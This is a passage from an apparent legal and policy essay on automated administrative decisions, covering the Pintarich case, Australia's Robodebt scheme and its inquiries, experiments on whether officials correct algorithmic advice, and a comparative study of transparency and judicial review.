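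The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. But they considered the circumstances unusual, and noted that an authority would normally need evidence to show that nobody had reached the conclusion stated in its letter.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would see the result as a decision. In his view, an official who dictates a letter and signs a mistyped version without checking it has still made a decision. Kerr also thought that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to technology, since agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

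Kerr has the better argument on how often this will happen. Celantano testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around", and an official who fills in fields without seeing the finished letter is hardly unusual in a tax office. Kerr is less convincing when he says that nothing should have alerted Pintarich to the mistake. Between the letter and the payment, the office sent three statements of account showing a growing balance. Pintarich could have assumed that the balance would disappear once he paid, but he was then trusting the computer-generated letter over the office's computer-generated statements.

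### Who loses under each view

Under the majority's view, the loss falls on whoever trusted the letter. Kerr pointed out that this could include the bank, which had lent money on the understanding that Pintarich would owe nothing more. During the appeal, the judges raised two other arguments: that the letter had created a contract, and that the office could not go back on a statement Pintarich had relied on. The court did not let him pursue them because he had not raised them at trial, when the office could have brought evidence against them. Another taxpayer might still succeed with either argument.

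Under Kerr's view, the public pays for a mistake in someone's favour, about $318,000 in this case before any further interest. That seems reasonable when the authority chose the template and could have checked the letter. The authority would also have some protection, because it can sometimes disregard a decision if a serious legal error makes it invalid. The tax office chose not to argue this.

The effects are different for someone like Anna Berg, who wants a decision set aside. If her automated refusal does not count as a decision, it cannot become final, but the office might argue that a court has nothing to review. She would then have to ask the court to order the office to decide. The majority accepted that their test might not apply to every issue, so a court could still treat the refusal as a decision that it can review.

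An official was involved in Pintarich's case throughout, but when a decision is fully automated, nobody reaches a conclusion about the individual. Under the majority's test, taken literally, no such decision would have legal force unless a statute provided otherwise. German scholars had the same worry about administrative acts made without a human will, until the legislature recognised such acts in 2017.

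### Statutes that deem a program's output to be a decision

Australian legislatures have dealt with the problem one statute at a time. Kerr's example is section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as a government agency's decision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary, who heads the department, arrange for programs to make any decision the secretary could make, and treats the result as the secretary's own decision.

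The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now holds that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026).

These deeming clauses cover only decisions that an authority has arranged for a program to make. The program in Pintarich's case was supposed to write letters, not to decide who should pay interest, so a clause like section 6A would probably not have helped him.

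Many Australian statutes allow an official to act only if "satisfied" of something, for instance that special circumstances make it fair to waive interest. A clause can deem a program to have been satisfied, but it cannot supply judgement, because the program takes into account only the factors specified in its rules. Senate committees therefore check whether a bill would automate discretionary or evaluative decisions and whether the system might apply fixed criteria too rigidly. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) lists deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts as examples of evaluative decisions.

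The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, goes further. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, it would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". This would remove the obstacle in *Pintarich* by declaring that a program can do what the majority thought only a person could. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that people's most basic rights were at stake and that automated NDIS decisions would become harder to review.

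Finally, a deeming clause settles whose decision it is but does not make the decision lawful. Section 6A was already in force when the government introduced Robodebt, the debt recovery scheme that became Australia's best-known failure of automation. There was little doubt about which department was responsible for the debts, but many of them did not exist.

### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to save money. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, compared the income that recipients had reported with their tax records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on what they had earned in that fortnight, but tax records gave totals for longer periods. To compare the two, the department often spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

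In an invented case with simplified rates, a waiter is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Recipients may earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. The waiter correctly reports no income. He then finds a job, stops receiving the benefit and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. His tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

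| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the averaged figures produce a debt of $5,525, although the waiter received exactly what he was entitled to by law. The program counted wages he earned after leaving the benefit as income in the months when he had none.

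Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for people without standard full-time hours and for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time that the department "can't possibly have done that".

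### Making recipients disprove the debt

The department wrote to recipients about the mismatch and asked them to explain it. If they did not reply or could not document their earnings for each fortnight, the department could use the average. The waiter might have needed payslips from a restaurant that had closed years earlier. The department had the power to demand payroll records from employers and had done so in the past, but collecting records case by case took staff time that the scheme was meant to save.

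This reversed the burden of proof. An authority that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt recipients had to pay unless they could disprove it. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described pensioners, students and jobseekers "trying to prove their innocence against a system that assumed guilt".

The scheme was unlawful mainly because it relied on averaging annual income. Under social security law, a recipient owed money only if the department had paid too much, and an annual average does not show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded that averaging as the department used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the statutory rules for calculating income. The software did the arithmetic as intended, and a more accurate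 program using the same annual figures would have made no difference.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. Ground News' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from almost 400,000 people. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

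### Why the department could lose and carry on

Many recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions in which the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging. The scheme still continued until 2019.

The design of the appeals system made this possible. A first-tier decision settled only the individual case, so the department could cancel that person's debt and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and recipients who gave up and paid never learned that others had won on the same point. An appeal to the second tier would have risked a published ruling against the whole method, so the department had a good reason not to appeal when it lost.

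The scheme ended only after recipients went to the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, accepting that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt. Shortly before, it had announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone.

### What the Royal Commission found

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In her July 2023 report, quoted by The New Daily (2023), Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She was struck by how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

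In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Yet the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 gave ministers the impression that the law did not need to change. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had not made obvious inquiries about this. She said he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2026). The Goulburn Post reported that she also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had fallen short in her obligations.

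In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings. Parts of the report went to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the Australian Public Service Commission and the law society that oversees solicitors in Canberra.

### Settlements and sanctions

Recipients had already brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 without admitting liability. It agreed to cancel the remaining debts, repay what it had collected and pay $112 million in compensation. Divided equally among 400,000 people, that would be $280 each. Holmes did not recommend a further compensation scheme. She considered one too complex to set up and, according to SBS News, preferred an increase in benefits.

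The evidence her inquiry uncovered then helped the claimants reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Fraser and Stardust (2025), who interviewed public interest litigators about such cases, borrow one participant's term for this kind of litigation, legal "retrofitting". It means that lawyers adapt existing law to an automated system after the system has caused harm. The Robodebt compensation came years after the debts, and the larger part depended on a public inquiry that claimants could not have ordered.

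Sanctions against individuals have been lighter. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had already left. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate the six people referred to it, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). It later reversed this decision and opened an investigation in April 2025.

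The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Commission cleared the other four, whom Information Age names as Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino.

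Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted based on this investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence would not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The NACC held that a minister was entitled to rely on officials' advice that the scheme was legal. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of Holmes's key findings. The inquiries differ partly because they asked different questions, and a minister can fail to make obvious inquiries without being corrupt. But they also disagree on whether Morrison should have noticed that the proposal was misleading.

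Both corruption findings concern people who misled other public bodies. Nobody has been found corrupt just for running an unlawful scheme, and an official who applied averaging in good faith may have done nothing punishable. Finland's 2023 rules require a named person to confirm that the rules in a program are lawful before it decides any cases. An official asked to sign such a statement about averaging would have had a strong reason to read the lawyers' advice.

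### The reform as of late 2026

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. Two concern automation in general, calling for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both. It consulted the public on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In mid-2026 it assigned the attorney-general to lead the work, but it had not enacted a framework by the end of November.

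In November 2025 the government made an assessment tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and the tool then determines the level of funding. iTnews reported that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were put into a lower category, and that assessors could not override the result. Human involvement therefore offered little protection, even though the assessors knew the person. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The government eventually relented, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

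Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The parliamentary tracking site OPAX summarises its main elements in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and make sure a person can override high-risk systems. With some exceptions, they could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. It would not itself authorise any automation, so each agency would still need a clause in its own legislation. Parliament had not voted on the bill by late November, and a bill from an independent member has little chance of passing without the government's support.

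A register would fill a gap in what agencies disclose. In January 2026 the federal information commissioner published a study of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none published its policy on how it used the technology. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to include key details of automated decision-making (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025). Someone who receives a debt notice could then learn from such a policy that the agency uses programs for such decisions, but would still have to ask how the program calculated the sum.

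## Whether officials correct the machine

Most of the rules described so far treat a decision differently if a person took part in it. Under SCHUFA it matters how strongly that person relied on the machine, and Italy makes the person solely responsible. But an official's involvement helps Anna Berg only if the official would notice and correct a wrong refusal. Field data and experiments give good reasons to doubt that officials would, though they do not all show the same failing.

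### Automation bias, selective adherence and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. An official with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Frequent agreement alone does not prove the bias, so a researcher has to show that people follow the machine even when it is wrong, or trust it more than they would trust a person who gives the same advice.

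Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits one's prejudices. An official who believes that warehouse workers hide income might act on a high risk score for Berg and dismiss the same score for a teacher. Some people show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and discount a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Training that warns officials not to trust the machine could therefore reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

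### Poland: counsellors who changed one profile in 170

Polish job centres used a scoring program from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III, which excluded them from most forms of support, and they could not appeal.

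Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures. Almost half of them (49.3 per cent) had used the option at least once, so they knew it existed.

This looks like automation bias, but blind trust cannot fully explain it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Many counsellors apparently accepted its results even though they did not find it useful.

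The software's design gave counsellors a reason to accept its profiles. They could accept a profile without doing anything, but to change one they had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. The ministry could check these changes.

Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which adds up to a full working day.

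Counsellors could also influence the profile through the answers they entered, and the figure of 0.58 per cent does not capture much of this. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a person's main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Human judgement therefore affected many results without appearing in the statistics, and unemployed people could not correct it because they did not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

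HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks accepted the computer's result as final, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the person wanted. In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human cognition. She attributes the weak oversight in Poland to policy, organisation, professional factors and technology. If she is right, telling counsellors about automation bias would have achieved little as long as they had five minutes per person.

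### Experiments with civil servants, recruiters and bankers

Experiments can show more clearly than field data whether people follow wrong advice. In 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands. Participants judged schoolteachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

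The 605 participants in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also showed no automation bias, but it did show selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

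The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have recognised the experiment's purpose and behaved better than they would at work. The absence of automation bias also does not show that they handled the advice well, because an official who trusts algorithms and experts equally may trust both too much.

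In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop a program from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Models trained on the results predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, while the "fair" ones did not.

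In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if they chose well. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one, so the warning apparently had little effect. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

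However, participants did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Participants often disagreed with the machine, but not in the cases where doing so would have stopped its discrimination.

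In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this in the setting the researchers tested, but it is less certain that they apply to benefits offices, where officials have a legal duty to treat people equally and may have to defend a refusal in court. Still, it is worrying that in follow-up interviews with thirteen participants, the professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, because benefits officials also have employers with targets.

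### Advice from language models

There is still little research on officials who use current language models. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, counts chatbots built on such models as welfare automation and notes that caseworkers regularly have to adapt their work to new systems.

The closest experiment comes from hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could control its bias, and based the simulation on their earlier study of three common systems. When the advice favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

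That is far more agreement than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. This may be because the candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong grounds to reject the advice. If so, officials may defer most in borderline cases, where a claimant has the most to gain from a second opinion.

Language models may also make errors harder to spot, because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong result. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written when ChatGPT was new, found it encouraging that millions of users easily noticed the chatbot's factual errors. That argument is weaker now, because current models make fewer obvious mistakes, and an official who has found two hundred drafts in a row correct will probably read the next one less carefully.

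### Green's objection: oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm, but Green finds that the evidence suggests they cannot.

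He then argues that such rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency whose fraud model is too unreliable to refuse claims alone can still defend using it to advise officials, and the law on human oversight makes this look responsible. If officials follow wrong advice, the agency and the supplier can blame them for not catching the error, which Italy's rule on the responsible official encourages.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can carry out the oversight the agency plans. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system.

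His argument is strong against laws that require a human and nothing more, but it does not show that oversight never works. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Even in Poland, 0.58 per cent of a million profiles would be 5,800 changes. These could matter a great deal to the people concerned, though nobody knows how many were improvements. Public approval of a system does not help someone like Berg, whose problem is a fact that the system's designers overlooked.

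Walter (2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that authorities should use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the task. Green also demands evidence, but he requires public approval as well. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

### Time, reasons, audits and review on request

The simplest reply to Green, that officials oversee machines badly because they have too much to do, is only partly right. Green himself remarks that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (Hindi, 2025). A cap on daily files would have helped in Poland, where counsellors could hardly ask all the questions. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only twelve pairs to judge, and they still let the discrimination through.

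An office could also make officials record their reasons for agreeing with the machine as well as for overruling it. This would remove the incentive built into the Polish software. But officials might paste in a standard sentence, or let a language model write one. A judgement is harder to fake if the official has to enter it before seeing the machine's answer. This takes longer, so an authority that bought the system to save staff time will be reluctant to do it for every file.

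The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials change. A rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, but a higher rate is weak evidence that officials are correcting the machine's errors. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and officials in both change 60. Both offices have an override rate of 6%, even if officials in one corrected all 50 errors and officials in the other changed only recommendations that were right.

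| | Wrong recommendations changed | Correct recommendations changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 40 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 6% |
| Office B | 3 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 6% |

Office A corrects most of the errors, while office B does no better than picking 60 files at random. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. The auditor can plant errors among the real files and count how many the officials catch, withdrawing the planted cases before any letter goes out. Alternatively, experienced officials can decide a random sample again without seeing the machine's answer. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend reviewing the overrides themselves, since these can introduce prejudice as well as remove it.

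Finally, instead of nominally checking every case, an authority could have officials review only those in which someone requests it. Finland and France largely rely on this for fully automated decisions. The reviewer then has fewer files, and the person can add information that the machine did not have, such as Berg's explanation about back pay. But many people do not ask for a review, and those who most need help may be the least likely to. Review on request therefore works best when officials also check a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

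### From no human to full reconsideration

The legal distinction between full and partial automation is too coarse to capture these differences. Galetta (2026), in *Die Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung durch Digitalisierung, Automatisierung und KI-Einsatz*, describes the boundary as increasingly blurred, partly because of what she calls the "default effect" among officials. A six-grade scale makes it easier to say what an authority is claiming and how it could prove the claim.

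| Grade | What people do | Evidence that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No human | Nobody sees the individual case | The system's log |
| 1. Supervision | Staff monitor the results and can stop the program | Regular samples, and errors that led to corrections |
| 2. Formal approval | An official releases results without examining them | A login and a time stamp |
| 3. Checking | An official reads the file and can change the result | Time spent per file, specific reasons, and a good catch rate for planted errors |
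| 4. Independent judgement | An official decides before seeing the machine's answer | A recorded first judgement, and data on how often officials then change it |
| 5. Full reconsideration | An official hears the person and decides the facts and the law afresh | Replies to the person's arguments, and reversals where the first decision was wrong |

Article 22 of the GDPR requires at least grade 3, but the official who approved four hundred refusals with one click is at grade 2. The Polish counsellors were formally at grade 3, but they had five minutes per person and changed almost nothing, so an authority would struggle to show that their review was above grade 2.

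A higher grade means more human work on the individual case, but not always better protection. Careful supervision at grade 1 might reveal that a program refuses everyone with back pay, and the office could then correct hundreds of decisions at once. At grade 2, an official's signature may make the refusal look more trustworthy than it is. An authority also has to grade how facts are collected separately from how the final decision is made. The counsellor who entered homelessness as "too much competition" strongly influenced the result without ever changing a profile.

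The tests for grade 3 can miss some errors, because auditors can plant only errors they have thought of. If nobody in Berg's office realises that back pay raises a legal question, nobody will plant a case about it, and the officials could catch every planted error and still refuse her. At grade 5, Berg can raise the question herself.

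## Access, annulment and compensation compared

Even a full reconsideration can end in another refusal. Anna Berg would then have to go to court, where she may want to see how the program worked, have the decision changed or recover her losses. Her chances vary by country. The best comparison is again the 2026 study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, which covers eleven legal systems: seven EU countries, the EU's own institutions, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Its national experts predicted how seven hypothetical disputes would end, so its findings are expert predictions rather than court rulings.

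### Seven invented disputes

- A platform refuses a restaurant owner a €5,000 pandemic bonus without saying why and does not let her apply again. The office tells her that the blocked application counts as a formal refusal.
- A local authority refuses a woman a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. It cites an AI system's negative opinion and says only that a licence would be against the public interest.
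- An algorithm sends a highly ranked teacher to a school far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues get their first choice. The authority will not show him the source code.
- A city adopts, without changes, a bus plan drawn up by a commercial language model. A passenger who had asked the city to keep her stop finds that it is now 900 metres away.
- A tax office demands extra tax and a penalty for fraud because a data-mining program flagged the taxpayer, whose income and tax were the same as the year before.
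- A program flags a recipient of unemployment benefit as a possible fraudster. The recipient must prove unemployment or repay the benefit with a penalty. Most of the people it flags are foreigners.
- Police software identifies a heavily tattooed football fan as a potential hooligan, and he gets a warning. When a rival supporter accuses him of assault, the authorities ban him from matches without checking the accusation.

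The first dispute resembles a real one described by the Dutch experts in *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026). A man applying for COVID-19 support could not complete the online form because a message said his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a screenshot of this message was not a decision he could challenge. In 2022 the District Court of Amsterdam held that it was, because the message rejected his application and gave a reason. The court considered the message's effect on the applicant, whereas the majority in *Pintarich* asked whether an official had reached a conclusion.

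A person may still have to wait before suing. According to De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, the football fan could challenge the warning itself in Germany and the Netherlands, but in China and before the EU courts he would have to wait for the ban. He would also have to wait in Austria, unless the police issued the warning as a formal decision. In the EU countries he may not need to prove that the software is biased against people with tattoos, because the AI Act prohibits predicting crimes from profiling alone.

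### Reasons, and what a court can do without them

Nearly all the experts consider an unexplained refusal unlawful, and most think it makes no difference whether a rule-based or a learning system produced it. They disagree about whether the authority may supply the reasons later. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, reports that English courts may accept later clarifications, while Italian and Spanish courts would annul the decision because of the original defect. (On Spain her chapter points both ways, since it also mentions case law that accepts reasons given during the proceedings.)

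A German authority can add the missing reasons during the objection or even in court. The court then examines whether the restaurant owner qualifies. If she does, it grants the bonus itself, and if she doesn't, it dismisses her claim despite the defect. This suits people who are right on the substance, but it gives authorities little reason to explain their decisions the first time.

In the tax dispute, the German, Estonian and French answers rely more on evidence than on reasons. A suspicion generated by the program does not prove that the taxpayer owes anything, particularly when nothing has changed since the previous year. The German, French and Austrian tax courts could also set the correct amount themselves. A Dutch court could send the case back with a deadline and instructions, and a British court would quash the decision and might declare how the authority must proceed. For a bound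 decision, a court that settles the matter itself spares the claimant a return to the authority, which may issue the same refusal with better reasons.

Someone who loses a benefit is in a stronger position than someone who never had it. German courts do not require a hearing before an authority rejects an application, because the applicant has no existing right to lose, although most German scholars disagree. Stopping a benefit takes away a right, so the authority must hear the person first, with some exceptions. American law makes a similar distinction. As the American experts, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, record in *Case 1*, the Supreme Court held in 1970 that an agency must follow fair procedures before it ends someone's welfare payments, but it is less clear what a rejected applicant can demand.

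### Source code and training data

Two chapters of the study seem to contradict each other on source code. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that when individual rights are at stake, most of the systems put transparency above a supplier's trade secrets. De Bellis finds that authorities in several countries could withhold the code. They differ mainly because they look at different disputes. De Bellis deals with tax, benefit fraud and policing, where authorities can also invoke public security or the investigation of offences, so people are least likely to see the code when the authority accuses them of something. The teacher would probably get the code in Italy or Spain, and in Estonia he could find it online. French law is generous in principle but would deny it to the taxpayer, the benefit recipient and the football fan.

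Austria is restrictive even outside these fields. According to *Case 4 Contested Bus Stop Relocation* (2026), trade secrets prevent the city from releasing the bus program's code. If the code is in the court's file, the judges may still withhold it from the claimant, according to the Austrian answer in *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026). In the United States, suppliers' property rights usually prevail too, but in 2023 a federal court found that Idaho had violated due process by keeping secret how a program calculated benefits for adults with developmental disabilities. China gives people a statutory right to an explanation, but Ferrari Zumbini knows of nobody who has obtained information about a public authority's algorithm in court.

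The AI Act may help the benefit recipient more than the study suggests. The Annex III entry on public benefits, which covers reclaiming them, contains no exception for fraud detection. De Bellis argues that fraud detection is not a high-risk use because Annex III excludes systems for "detecting financial fraud", but that exclusion belongs to the separate entry on credit scoring.

De Bellis also concludes that courts in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States would order access to training data. The European evidence for this is thin, because the leading Italian and Dutch rulings concerned programs that followed rules written by people and so had no training data. A court asked to release thousands of old fraud files would also have to protect the people named in them.

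Simple statistics may be more useful to someone who suspects discrimination. In Austria, an association could ask how many foreigners and how many nationals the program had flagged, according to *Case 6 Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026), and a Dutch authority might have to provide similar figures. In the Netherlands, suspicious figures can shift the burden of proof to the authority, which must then show that its system does not discriminate. A German court would probably never consider whether the system discriminates, because the demand for repayment stands if the recipient cannot prove unemployment, and the General Equal Treatment Act does not cover nationality.

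### AERIUS: choices, data and assumptions

A Dutch judgment from 2017 offers a more practical answer than handing over source code. Officials had decided on permits using a government program called AERIUS, which calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a cattle farm, will deposit on protected nature sites. Environmental groups challenged some of the permits. They could see the program's results but not how it had calculated them.

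On 17 May 2017 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, held that this put opponents at an unfair disadvantage, because they cannot effectively contest the result of a program that works as a black box. The authority must therefore disclose the program's choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on its own initiative, in a form that others can use. For a farm, these might include the distance at which the program stops counting (a choice), the number of animals (data) and the emissions of a certain type of barn (an assumption). An opponent's expert can then redo the calculation with a different figure and show the court how the result changes.

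This duty goes further than the GDPR. It applies without a request, and it protects people whose personal data the program never processed, such as a neighbour or an environmental group. In Berg's case, the office would have to disclose that it tested a single month, took the figure from the wage register and assumed that all wages in the register were regular income. She needs to attack that assumption, and she would find it more easily in such a list than in the code.

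Other Dutch courts adopted the duty of disclosure. The Supreme Court applied it in August 2018 to the official valuation of a property, and the Dutch experts in *Case 7* (Zußner, 2026) also cite a 2019 ruling by the highest court for social security. They add that the duty is strictest for case-specific data, though the authority need not release all of these data if it explains its choices about them. The duty remained after the nitrogen programme ended in 2019 because it did not protect nature well enough.

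The duty to disclose has been weaker for fraud models. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government databases to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. The state kept its risk model and indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague did not order the state to publish them. But it found that without them it could not judge whether the intrusion into people's private lives was proportionate, and held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state lost the use of SyRI, but people the system had already flagged could not learn from the ruling why they had been flagged.

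The Dutch experts do not expect drastically different rules for learning systems. An authority could disclose which data it trained a model on, what the model predicts and the score at which the authority acts. But the AERIUS duty works best for choices that people made and can explain, and nobody chose the model's individual weights.

### The bus stop and the language model

In the bus dispute, the city can explain why it wanted a more efficient network, but nobody can explain why the model moved the passenger's stop or whether it took her objection into account. In *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026), Dutch and American law are the most favourable to her, because a plan that nobody can explain breaches the duty to give reasons or counts as arbitrary. An English court would ask whether the city gave up its discretion by adopting the plan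 unchanged. An Italian court could examine both how the city built the system and whether the result was rational.

In Germany and Austria, her claim would probably fail before a court considered any of this. German courts require claimants to show that the authority violated a right of their own, but the rules on bus planning protect the public as a whole. In Spain and Estonia, she could complain to the city, which could reconsider the route but would not have to.

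These limits make some sense, since every bus plan disappoints somebody and there is no single correct route. But they also mean that in several countries the least explainable system in the study faces the least judicial scrutiny. Although a bus stop is a minor matter, the same reasoning would apply if a city used a language model to decide where to close schools.

Ferrari Zumbini suggests that authorities and courts will increasingly have to work backwards from a system's results. If they cannot follow how a model reached one decision, they can at least examine thousands of its decisions for errors or unequal treatment. A single claimant can show them only one decision, so this kind of review depends on who else is allowed to sue.

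### Associations in court

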